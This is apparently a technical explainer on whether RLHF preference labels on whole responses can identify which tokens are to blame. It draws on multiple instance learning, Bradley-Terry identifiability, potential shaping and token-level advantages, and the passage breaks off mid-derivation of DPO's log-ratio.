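# Recovering token-level blame from whole-response preference labels: what multiple instance learning theory allows

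## Whole-response labels and the question of which tokens are to blame

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but people compare whole responses. They read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and this choice is called a preference label. If a response loses because of a single wrong date in its fourth paragraph, the label doesn't identify the date as the reason.

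Many researchers would like to identify which tokens are to blame for a whole-response label. Several research groups use preference labels alone to train dense reward models, which score each token, sentence or step and not only the finished response. Whether the labels or the model's design determine those scores is largely a mathematical question. Researchers have studied a closely related question since the 1990s in multiple instance learning, the theory of learning about single items from labels on groups of items.

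### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, a second model that predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. OpenAI described an early and much-copied version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on its InstructGPT models. Its team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

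Comparisons are popular because people find them easy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. In some domains, people found it easier to compare two clips than to give one an absolute score, and the comparisons were just as useful. AI-generated data has since replaced human work in much of the pipeline, but according to Lambert, the leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

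The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it, and y₁ ≻ y₂ means the judge prefers y₁. P is the probability of that choice given the prompt. The reward r(x, y) is one real number for the whole response y, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the judge prefers each half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the judge prefers it with 73% probability, and if it is higher by 2, with 88% probability.

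To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the data, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and a single reward means nothing on its own. OpenAI's team set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that responses written by its contractors averaged 0. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which computes the reward from the network's internal state at the last token of the response.

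The language model then repeatedly writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. InstructGPT's training did include one signal at every token, a penalty for drifting from the starting model's probabilities, but that penalty doesn't measure whether the token was good.

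### Why one score at the end is sparse

In reinforcement learning, a reward can follow every action. If each token counts as an action, the standard setup gives a reward of zero after every token except the last, which is why researchers call the reward sparse. In a numerical example from Lambert, two responses score 3 and 1, so their average is 2. A common type of algorithm then assigns +1 to every token of the better response and −1 to every token of the worse one, so a good opening sentence in the worse response gets the same −1 as the mistake that follows it.

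Learning is still possible, but it takes more samples. A harmless phrase turns up in good responses about as often as in bad ones, so the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel over many samples. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, says that an episode of training supplies a fixed number of bits of information however many tokens the response contains. A model that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem can learn from the reward that 21 is wrong, but not whether it took the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake.

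There is direct evidence that assigning credit to the relevant tokens improves training. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares two training methods for responses that earn several rewards at once, such as one for correct formatting and another for content. Both methods compute the same credit for each reward, but one spreads it evenly over all tokens and the other concentrates it on the tokens that the reward depends on (for tool calls, the formatting reward depends only on the tags, which a program checks). The method with targeted credit had the better average result on all three tasks and with all six models. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also reports faster improvement from more accurate token-level credit. Neither result shows whether people's comparisons of whole responses can supply accurate token-level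 credit.

### Key chains, molecules and responses

Multiple instance learning began with a problem in drug design. A drug molecule works by fitting into a pocket on a much larger molecule, and it can take many shapes because its bonds rotate. A chemist can measure whether the molecule is active but usually can't tell which of its shapes fits the pocket. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) compares the chemist to a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens a supply room. The staff hand over whole key chains, each with at least one working key, and won't let the locksmith try the door.

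Their formal version has two functions. An unknown function g gives each shape of a molecule the value 1 if it fits and 0 if it does not. The observed result f for the molecule is then

f(m) = 1 if g = 1 for at least one shape of m, and f(m) = 0 otherwise.

In the vocabulary that grew out of this work, the molecule is a bag, each of its shapes is an instance, and the learner is given labels only for bags. An inactive label means that none of the molecule's shapes fit, whereas an active label means only that at least one does, so the learner has to work out which. Dietterich and colleagues tested several algorithms on molecules that people had sniffed and judged to be musky or not. Algorithms that ignored the bag structure did very poorly, while the best of those that searched for the responsible shapes predicted 89% of the molecules correctly.

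Researchers soon applied the method outside chemistry. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, used it to pick stocks and to learn what a person looks like from a series of images. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, give a text example in which a document is a bag of passages and belongs to a category if at least one passage does.

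In RLHF, the bag is a response and its label is the human judgment. The instances can be tokens, sentences or the steps of an argument. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) scores sentences but still trains on labels for whole responses. We must also choose an aggregation rule, the function that turns the hidden instance labels into the bag label. For text, the rule from the musk work becomes the one-fault rule, under which a response is bad if and only if it contains at least one fault.

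This rule is easy to get backwards because it can be stated in terms of either badness or goodness. Let bᵢ be 1 if part i of a response is bad and 0 if it is good. Under the one-fault rule, the badness of the whole response is B = max(b₁, …, bₙ). If we label goodness instead, with gᵢ = 1 − bᵢ and G = 1 − B, the same rule becomes G = min(g₁, …, gₙ), so a response is good only if all its parts are good. "Good if any part is good" is a different rule, under which one good sentence would make the whole response good, however bad the rest was. A fault in text corresponds to the working key in the locksmith's story, even though the key was what everybody wanted. A good response corresponds to the inactive molecule, since its label implies that none of its parts is bad.

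### What a preference leaves out

Preference labels depart from this scheme in two ways. First, each label applies to two bags together. Dietterich and colleagues could label a molecule active without comparing it to another. A preference label gives only the order of two responses. If a fault decided that order, it might be a bad passage in the losing response or the lack of a good one.

The other departure is more damaging, because a preference never guarantees that the winner is free of faults. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative, and that sometimes every response is wrong. If a judge never erred and cared only about whether a response had any faults, a strict preference would mean that the winner had none. But real judges also weigh clarity, tone and how serious a mistake is, and they will pick the less bad of two bad responses.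 Ties don't identify faultless responses either, since two responses can be equally good or equally wrong. Preference labels therefore lack the most useful kind of evidence in the musk problem, a bag in which every instance is known to be negative.

Developers can collect that evidence separately. When OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT, its contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contained a hallucination (an invented fact). An answer of "no" is a proper bag label and rules out that one kind of fault throughout the response. The comparisons used to train the reward model don't include such answers.

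### Three meanings of token blame

Suppose a user asks what a 40-dollar shirt costs at 25% off, and a model responds, "25% of 40 is 12, so it costs 28 dollars." The discount should be 10 dollars and the price 30, so the judge rejects the response. How much "12" and "28" are each to blame depends on what blame means, and researchers use at least three definitions. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with a few tokens grouped together.

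| Meaning of blame | "25% of 40 is" | "12" | "so it costs" | "28" | "dollars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a total score of −4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Hidden fault label (1 = fault) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in the chance of a good response | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, a token's blame is its share of a sum. The response's reward is the sum of its token scores, r(x, y) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these totals. Christiano and colleagues used this form for video clips, with one score per time step, and *MT-RewardTree* (2025), a study of reward models for machine translation, uses the same formula with tokens. But because the judge's choice depends only on the total, scores of −4 for "12" and 0 for "28" would predict it exactly as well as the scores in the table.

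In the middle row, blame is a yes-or-no property, as in the one-fault rule. Both numbers are faults, because either would spoil the response if the other were correct. The blame is not divided between them, and two faults make the response no worse than one.

The bottom row depends on the order of writing. A prefix is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far, and its value V is the expected result if the model carries on from there. Let the result be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The blame of token t is then the change that it brings about:

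Aₜ = V(prefix including token t) − V(prefix before token t)

Before writing "12", the model had, say, a 95% chance of finishing with a good response. Under the one-fault rule, "12" reduces that chance to zero, so "28" cannot lower it further and gets no blame, although it is false. A true but unhelpful remark may also make later mistakes likely, and it then gets blame without being a fault. Lambert makes the same distinction for reward models trained on human labels for each step of a solution. Those labels record whether the step is correct, which need not match whether the model is on the right path.

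The distinction in this table can explain disputes about whether a method "finds the bad tokens". For example, a method that puts all the blame on "12" recovers the changes in expected result but not the fault labels.

### Identifiable, or merely hard to estimate

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value under the stated assumptions. If two different sets of token scores predict exactly the same pattern of preferences, the scores are not identifiable, and no statistical method can choose between them using preference data alone.

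Having too little data is a different and milder problem. People disagree about which response is better. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A small sample of such labels gives a rough estimate of which response people tend to prefer, and collecting more labels improves the estimate.

Doran and Ray describe a case where more data of the same kind doesn't help. A learner has to find out what a spoon is from images labelled as containing a spoon or not, but spoons and forks always appear together. Even after a million such images, the learner can't tell which of the two objects the label refers to. One image of a fork alone, labelled "no spoon", would settle it. The shirt example has the same problem if "12" and "28" only ever occur together. However many of these responses judges reject, the reason could be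 "12" alone, "28" alone or both. Separating them requires a different kind of response, perhaps one that gets the discount right and the price wrong.

The usual check on a reward model, which tests how often it correctly predicts comparisons held out from training, will not detect this. If the held-out comparisons are of the same kind as the training data, then token scores that fit the training data equally well also fit the held-out comparisons equally well, so a model can predict perfectly while assigning blame to the wrong tokens. It will still output definite scores for "12" and "28". Where the data don't determine those scores, they depend on the network's architecture, its random starting weights and the details of its training.

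## If token scores add up: what comparisons fix and what they leave free

The simplest aggregation rule for text adds up the token scores to give the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Whether preference labels then fix the token scores depends mostly on whether the model lets a token's score vary with context. If the score may depend on everything written before the token, the labels fix nothing beyond the totals, but ordinary preference data can fix almost every score if a token has the same score wherever it occurs.

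### When a score may depend on the whole prefix

In the shirt example, "12" was wrong because it followed "25% of 40 is". After "30% of 40 is" it would have been right. So it seems natural to let a token's score depend on its prefix, with s(h, a) as the score of token a after prefix h. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models text generation in the same way, as a series of decisions in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. Writing a token only adds it to the end of the prefix, so the only way to reach a given prefix is to write its tokens in order.

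That fact gives a short proof of how much freedom the scores have. Suppose two score assignments, s and s′, give the same total to every complete response to some prompt. For each prefix h, let S(h) be the sum of the s scores along the path to h, let S′(h) be the sum of the s′ scores, and let

Φ(h) = S′(h) − S(h)

Since there is only one path to h, Φ(h) is a single number. It is 0 for the bare prompt, where nothing has a score yet, and 0 again for every complete response, because the totals agree. When token a turns prefix h into the longer prefix ha, the running difference changes by s′(h, a) − s(h, a). Rearranging gives

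s′(h, a) = s(h, a) + Φ(ha) − Φ(h)

This kind of change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential function. It moves reward between steps by adding the difference in Φ between successive prefixes. Conversely, if Φ is 0 for the prompt and for complete responses, changing the scores by the formula leaves the total for every response the same, because each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

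Here are three ways to score a three-token response whose total is −2. The last column gives the potential function that turns the top row into each of the others.

| Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total | Φ after tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 3, 0, 0 |

Every row gives this response the same 12% chance of being picked by a judge over a rival with a total of 0. But the blame falls on the first token in the top row, on the last token in the middle row, and on the second token in the bottom row, where the first token gets credit.

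The token scores remain undetermined even though many responses begin with the same token. Suppose another response shares the first token and has scores of −2, 1 and 0, which add up to −1. Moving from the top row to the middle row raises the shared token's score to 0 in both responses. The other response can keep its total if its scores become 0, −1 and 0. Its second token then goes from credit to blame, a change that no comparison of complete responses can reveal.

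Suppose a language has two token types and every response is three tokens long. A token can follow a particular prefix in 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 ways, so there are 14 token scores, but the 8 complete responses have only 8 totals. Fixing those totals leaves six numbers free, one for each prefix that is neither the bare prompt nor a complete response. With longer responses and larger vocabularies, there are far more of these unfinished prefixes.

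Preference labels fix the total scores of responses only up to a constant for each prompt, because judges compare responses to the same prompt and a constant added to all of their rewards cancels out. A total of −2 could just as well be +3 if the prompt's other totals also rose by 5. Fixing the totals even this far requires enough comparisons between responses. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, restates the classical condition for the Bradley-Terry model that the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, so that chains of comparisons link every item to every other. If judges only compared responses of equal length, no chain would link a three-token response to a five-token one, and each length would have its own free constant too.

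### The general result, and when the freedom is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version for decision problems of all kinds. In a maze, unlike in text, several routes can lead to the same square, so the proof has to show that the running difference is the same by every route. Under the theorem, unlimited comparisons of complete runs, with Bradley-Terry noise, fix the reward function up to potential shaping, a shared constant, and the rewards of steps that can never occur. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and discounts later rewards, but the argument for text needs neither assumption.

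Skalse and colleagues explain why this ambiguity doesn't matter to many people. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is optimal. If developers want only the language model that earns the highest possible reward, and have an algorithm that finds it, any of the equivalent score assignments will do. But the ambiguity matters to someone looking for the wrong date in the fourth paragraph, because equivalent assignments can blame different tokens. Skalse and colleagues also point out that practical algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best behaviour. When training stops short of it, two equivalent assignments can produce language models that behave differently.

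In theory, comparing fragments would remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, including single steps and empty fragments, fix the reward of every possible step. With text, a judge would have to compare, for example, the token "12" after its prefix with writing nothing, based only on the reward earned within the fragment.

People may not judge fragments by the sum of their scores. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the scrape lowers the second clip's sum and the crash happens after the first clip ends, but they suspect that most people would prefer the second. They also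 collected human preferences in a grid world, and a model based on how far each clip departs from optimal decisions predicted those preferences better than the sum did. Similarly, an opening paragraph may contain no error and still lead an argument into a dead end.

### What reward models output in the middle of a response

The proof shows which scores are possible, but a trained network might still learn sensible ones. This matters because some methods use a reward model to guide a language model while it writes, without changing the language model itself. At each step, the reward model scores the prefix extended by each likely next token, and the method raises the probability of the tokens with high scores.

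Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, objected that these reward models learned only from complete responses. Their Theorem 1 states that a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses can assign any value to an unfinished one. The proof is that each prefix score is a sum of token scores, but the data give values only for complete responses, so there are more unknowns than equations. In their extreme example, the reward model outputs 0 for every prefix until the last token and then outputs the correct total. It fits the preference labels perfectly but gives the language model no guidance until only one token is left. The path argument above describes this freedom exactly, since choosing an arbitrary prefix score means choosing an arbitrary Φ.

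In another small check, two people looked at 40 pairs of summaries, some complete and some cut off after 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and chose the more promising one in each pair. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs. On the shortened pairs it agreed 50%, 43% and 50% of the time, which is about chance. These figures are very rough, since there were only around ten pairs at each length.

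In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models from seven base models on about 80,000 preference pairs. After ordinary training, the models picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time from their outputs at the end of both responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time from their outputs halfway through. Nikulkov then added two terms to the training loss. One pulls the output at every token towards the final output, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token. For the largest model, halfway accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while final accuracy went from 93.5% to 93.6%.

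These results come close to demonstrating the theorem directly, because they show that two models can do equally well on whole responses and still produce very different scores within them. They also rule out a lack of information in the first half of a response as the explanation for the poor halfway scores. The information was there, but the ordinary loss didn't reward the model for using it at that point. In a sequence of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the ordinary model's score fluctuated from token to token, while the modified model's score dropped sharply at the error. That is only one example, and accuracy at the halfway point doesn't measure whether a model assigns blame to the right token.

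Other measurements make reward models look better. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scored partial responses to 50 prompts with an ordinary reward model. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), the scores of the first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the final scores. These results are consistent with Theorem 1, which allows arbitrary scores but doesn't require them, and a network trained on complete responses may well score incomplete ones sensibly. The correlations also overstate how well the models score partial responses. Some responses in *InCo-DPO* were shorter than 100 tokens, so their partial and final scores were identical. Both calculations also mix different prompts, and if some prompts get higher scores than others, that alone produces a correlation. Choosing between two responses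 to the same prompt is a harder test, which Nikulkov's ordinary models nearly failed.

Rashid and colleagues proposed also training on prefixes, with each prefix inheriting the label of its response. If one summary beats another, the model is trained to score its first ten tokens above the other's first ten. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the log-odds that a response with the first prefix beats a response with the second. This difference is well defined only because of the added inheritance rule, and it doesn't show whether any token in a prefix is a fault. In their summarisation test, guiding generation with this model gave an average reward of 2.06, compared with 1.57 for an ordinary reward model with the same way of choosing tokens. In the dialogue test, the two models did equally well.

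### One score for each token type

Now suppose that a token type, such as the word "however", has the same score in every position and after every prefix. Let n_v(y) be the number of times type v occurs in response y, and let w_v be its score. The reward is then

r(y) = Σ_v w_v n_v(y)

where the sum runs over all types in the vocabulary. This belongs to a family of models with a long history. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall had already extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1973 to scores that are linear in known features. Here the features are token counts.

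For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, let d_v = n_v(y₁) − n_v(y₂) be the difference in their counts of type v. If judges prefer y₁ with probability p, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_v w_v d_v

The left side is the log-odds of the preference. Unlimited judgments of the same pair determine p exactly, so every compared pair gives one linear equation in the unknown scores. Two lists of scores, w and w′, fit all the data equally well if Σ_v (w_v − w′_v) d_v = 0 for every compared pair, that is, if w − w′ is at right angles to every vector d. If the vectors d span the whole space, w − w′ must be zero, so the scores are identifiable. Otherwise, some nonzero vector u is at right angles to all of them, and adding any multiple of u to the scores changes no prediction. The scores are therefore identifiable exactly when the compared pairs supply as many linearly independent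 count differences as there are token types, which is called the rank condition.

Take a language with three types, A, B and C, and let a, b and c be their scores.

| Pair | Difference in counts of A, B, C | Judges who prefer the first | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC and BC | 1, −1, 0 | 73% | a − b = 1 |
| AB and AC | 0, 1, −1 | 12% | b − c = −2 |
| BA and BC | 1, 0, −1 | 27% | a − c = −1 |
| ABC and AB | 0, 0, 1 | 73% | c = 1 |

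The first two equations imply the third, so comparing BA with BC adds no information, however many people judge the pair. These three pairs still let us add the same constant to every score. For example, a, b and c could be 0, −1 and 1, but they could also be 2, 1 and 3, where no type is bad, or −2, −3 and −1, where all are. The last pair fixes c = 1, which gives a = 0 and b = −1.

The last pair succeeds because its responses differ in length. In a pair of equal length, the count differences add up to zero, so adding the same constant to every token's score doesn't change the comparison. From a dataset that contains only such pairs, we can rank the token types and measure the gaps between their scores, but we can't determine whether an average token is good or bad. This matters when a language model can choose the length of its responses. If the constant is too high, the model can earn more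 reward by padding, and if it is too low, the shortest response earns the most. Knox and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their decision problems, where preferences based on summed reward aren't guaranteed to identify an equivalent reward function when runs can differ in length.

Comparisons also can't separate the scores of tokens that always occur together. In well-formed text, for example, an opening bracket nearly always comes with a closing one. If their counts are equal in every response, raising one score by 10 and lowering the other by 10 changes no total, so only the sum of the two scores is identifiable. The same is true of "12" and "28" in the shirt example if no response contains one without the other. Every complete response contains exactly one end-of-text marker, so the difference in its count between two responses is always zero, and no amount of comparison data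 can determine its score. This is harmless because the marker adds the same amount to every response's total.

Choosing the better response is easier than recovering all the scores. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are linear in known features. Their algorithm's expected shortfall in reward falls exponentially with the number of comparisons if the feature difference between any two responses to the same prompt lies in the span of the differences that judges have compared. A method can then write the new difference as a weighted sum of the old ones and combine the observed log-odds with the same weights, as the a − c equation above follows from two others. They also proved that without this condition, no algorithm can drive the shortfall to zero in every case, even with unlimited data. A dataset with inseparable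 brackets can meet the condition, so a model may choose the best response every time and still have arbitrary scores for each bracket.

### Why noisy judges reveal more

The equations in the table came from percentages, which exist only because judges disagree. If a judge always picked the response with the higher total, each equation would become an inequality. The four pairs would then show only that A scores above B, that C scores above both, and that C is positive. Scores of 0, −1 and 1 for A, B and C satisfy this, as do 0, −100 and 1, or 0.9, 0.8 and 1. Comparing longer responses, such as three As against two Cs, would narrow down the ratios between scores. But doubling every score never changes which total is higher, so no comparison could determine the scale.

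Skalse and colleagues proved the same for decision problems in general and noted the oddity that noisy comparisons contain more information than noiseless ones. With Bradley-Terry noise, judges make more mistakes when two responses are closer in value, so their error rate measures the gap. Noiseless comparisons give only the order, which isn't always enough to make good decisions. Suppose three responses are worth 0, 1 and 3, and a language model can either write the middle one for certain or take a path that leads to the best or the worst with equal chance. The second option is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better. If the middle response were worth 2, the order would be the same but the first option would be better.

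The scale that noise provides depends on the judge. Knox and colleagues note that scaling up the rewards has the same effect as making the judge's choices less random. A score of −2 therefore describes an effect on these particular judges' choices, and more careful judges with the same opinion would have produced a score further from zero.

All of this assumes that the noise follows the same rule for every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops that assumption and lets judges pay more attention to some pairs than to others, and lean towards one response for reasons unrelated to its reward. If both can vary freely between pairs, any list of rewards can fit any set of preference probabilities, because the leanings can be chosen to make up the difference. Neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind can help. This could realistically affect token blame. If most judges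 skim past an invented citation, they will prefer the response without it only slightly more than half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model will give a serious fault only a small penalty.

### Averages, rankings and the size of the bag

Researchers in multiple instance learning have studied the same problem with labels that are sums or averages. In *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) considered bags in which every instance has a hidden number and the learner sees only a summary, such as the average. They introduced a weaker standard of success called consistency up to an equivalence relation. Two settings of a model are equivalent if they give the observed data the same likelihood. A method meets the standard if, as the amount of data grows, it approaches the set of settings equivalent to the true one, even though it can't choose between them.

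Zhang and colleagues proved that the averages of bags identify the function that predicts each instance's number. If the data contain only the order of two instances, the function is identifiable up to an additive constant. The reasoning resembles the rank condition. Suppose two functions predict the same average for almost every bag, and let g be their difference. Then g(x₁) + … + g(x_K) = 0 for almost every combination of K instances. Changing x₁ while keeping the others the same can't change the sum, so g must be constant. The sum is then K times that constant, so the constant must be zero. With a comparison of two instances, g(x₁) − g(x₂) = 0 still makes g constant, but the constant can have any value.

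Their experiments agreed with the theory. On data from a power plant, a model trained on the average label of each bag of four instances had a mean squared error of 12.8 on single instances, compared with 11.8 for a model trained on individual labels. Giving each instance its bag's average as its label led to an error of 170. A model trained on rankings alone had an error of 26 after the best constant was added to its predictions.

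The theorems depend on two independence assumptions. The bag's label must depend only on the hidden numbers, and each hidden number must depend only on its own instance. Zhang and colleagues warn that the second assumption can fail if people collect the data group by group, so that the instances in a bag resemble each other. The tokens of a response are an extreme case, since the language model generates each one based on all the earlier ones. Treating a token together with its whole prefix as the instance might seem to satisfy the assumption, but then the last instance of a response contains all the others. The proof fails because it requires changing x₁ without changing the other instances, so potential shaping is possible again.

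Even when the scores are identifiable, large bags make them expensive to estimate. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, analysed linear models trained on the average labels of bags. One of their methods uses a bag loss, which compares only the average prediction for a bag with its label. (A reward model that sums token scores also uses a bag loss, with two responses in each comparison.) With n instances in bags of size k, and d unknown coefficients, this method is ordinary least squares with only n/k data points, so it needs n to be at least kd. The total variance of the estimated coefficients approaches

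σ² / (n/(kd) − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single instance's label. Suppose there are 20 instances for each coefficient. With individual labels the variance is about 0.05σ². It rises to 0.33σ² with bags of five and to σ² with bags of ten, and at a bag size of 20 it becomes infinite.

Javanmard and colleagues compared this with giving every instance its bag's average label, which is close to what happens when a reinforcement learning algorithm gives each token the same credit. Sharing the label gives much lower variance but introduces bias. The formula implies that, with plenty of data, it shrinks the coefficients to about 1/k of their true size, because each instance explains only a small part of its label. When they predicted house prices with a neural network, the pure bag loss worked best for bags of 80, the shared label worked best for bags of 240, and mixtures of the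 two worked best for sizes in between. Many responses contain a similar number of tokens. The formulas assume that features are independent and normally distributed, which word counts are not.

*Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) constructs an estimate of the training loss whose variance doesn't grow with bag size, though there are still only as many labels as bags. *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (2024) gives a simple example of a limitation that no estimator can avoid. Suppose every instance's hidden label is a random number between 0 and 1, and a model always predicts one half. Its mean squared error is 1/12 on single instances but only 1/1,200 on the average of a bag of 100, because the errors cancel. A model with a small error on whole responses can therefore have an error a hundred times larger on tokens.

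### What it costs to ignore context

Meeting the rank condition for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes nearly 100,000 linearly independent comparisons, which is demanding but achievable, since preference datasets of that size exist. The bigger problem is the assumption that a token is equally good or bad everywhere. It gives "12" the same score after "25% of 40 is", where it is wrong, as after "30% of 40 is", where it is right. Unlimited data would still give "12" a definite score, but that score would depend on how often the token happened to appear in wrong and right answers in the dataset. Such an average association between a token and losing is of little use for finding the mistake in a particular response.

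If a token's score can also depend on the token before it, the scores are no longer identifiable. For example, we can raise the score of "however" by 1 after every possible predecessor and lower by 1 the score of whatever token comes directly after it, including the marker that ends the text. The two changes cancel, so every response keeps the same total, and even perfect data can't show whether the fault lies with "however" or with the word after it. This is potential shaping again, with a potential function that depends only on the latest token. The same change works for every token type except the end marker, so there is one free number for each of those types. Longer contexts add more free numbers.

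One advantage of scores that ignore context is that data can prove them wrong. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relies on a similar rank condition, warns that people generally don't know whether a reward is really linear in the chosen features. Linearity in token counts is easy to test. Two responses with the same tokens in a different order have the same total score, so judges should pick each of them half the time. But anyone who knows the shirt costs 30 dollars will prefer "it costs 30 dollars, not 28" to "it costs 28 dollars, not 30", so scores that ignore context fail the test.

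## Defining blame as the change in expected result

When a token's score may depend on its prefix, there are many ways to divide a response's total score among its tokens that fit the preference labels equally well. Researchers can still choose one by convention. They usually define a token's blame as the amount by which it lowers the response's expected result. That expected result depends on which policy writes the remaining tokens, which preference labels don't specify.

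In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of every possible next token after every prefix, so a language model is a policy. As in the shirt example, V(h) is the average reward when a stated policy continues from prefix h, and the credit or blame for adding token a is

A(h, a) = V(ha) − V(h)

Researchers call this quantity the advantage. *AgentRM* (2025) describes it as the benefit of an action relative to the alternatives at the same point. That description fits because V(h) is the average of V(ha) over the tokens the policy might write next, so a token gets blame only if it is worse than the policy's average choice.

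Over a complete response, the advantages sum to r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the value of the prompt alone. Because V(x) is the same for every response to that prompt, the advantages are one of the equivalent score assignments, with V as the potential function.

Advantages are identifiable once the policy is known, unlike token scores in general. Enough comparisons, covering every response the policy might produce, determine the rewards of whole responses up to a constant for each prompt. That constant shifts V(ha) and V(h) equally, so it cancels in the difference V(ha) − V(h).

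### How blame changes with the policy

Suppose a response consists of a start, "a" or "b", and an ending, good or bad. A good ending gets a reward of 1 and a bad ending gets 0, whatever the start. The policy chooses the two starts equally often. The probability of a good ending is 0.2 after "a" and 0.8 after "b", so the prompt has a value of 0.5. The change in value is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for "a" and +0.3 for "b".

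Now suppose further training teaches the model to recover from "a", so that it reaches a good ending with probability 0.8 after either start.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prompt | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score of "a" | −0.3 | 0 |
| Score of a good ending after "a" | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Score of a bad ending after "a" | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The start "a" is no longer to blame, although the judgments of finished responses are all unchanged. In both columns, a good ending after "a" scores exactly 1 more than a bad one. The blame has moved to the bad ending because the model now usually produces a good one.

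Measuring blame against a perfect policy gives different values again. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) defines the value of a partial solution as the chance of reaching the correct final answer, and shows that the advantages of the optimal policy can serve as rewards. In the example, a perfect policy reaches a good ending from either start, so both starts get 0 and a bad ending gets −1. No token can get positive credit under a perfect policy, because the expected result was already as good as possible.

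Developers can estimate these values by having the policy finish each prefix several times and scoring the results. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ten-step solution with eight completions per step, which requires 80 extra responses for a single prompt. In the paper's experiments, collecting step labels this way took about 39 times as much computation as training an ordinary reward model. A program checks the completions' answers or a reward model scores them, with no human judgment, so any error in the reward model carries over into the blame.

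### Deriving the log-ratio

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, avoids the extra completions. It trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and afterwards each token has a ready-made score:

β log(π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h))

Here π is the trained model and π_ref is the reference model, usually the same model before preference training. This log-ratio is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if less likely. β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for an ideally trained model, the log-ratio is also a change in value.

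Their derivation starts with any token scores s(h, a) that add up to the rewards of whole responses. Let V*(h) be the best result obtainable from the rest of the response after prefix h, counting the expected future scores minus the penalties. It is 0 for a finished response. Writing token a after h is therefore worth

Q(h, a) = s(h, a) + V*(ha)

before the penalty for that token. The best policy chooses its next-token probabilities to maximise

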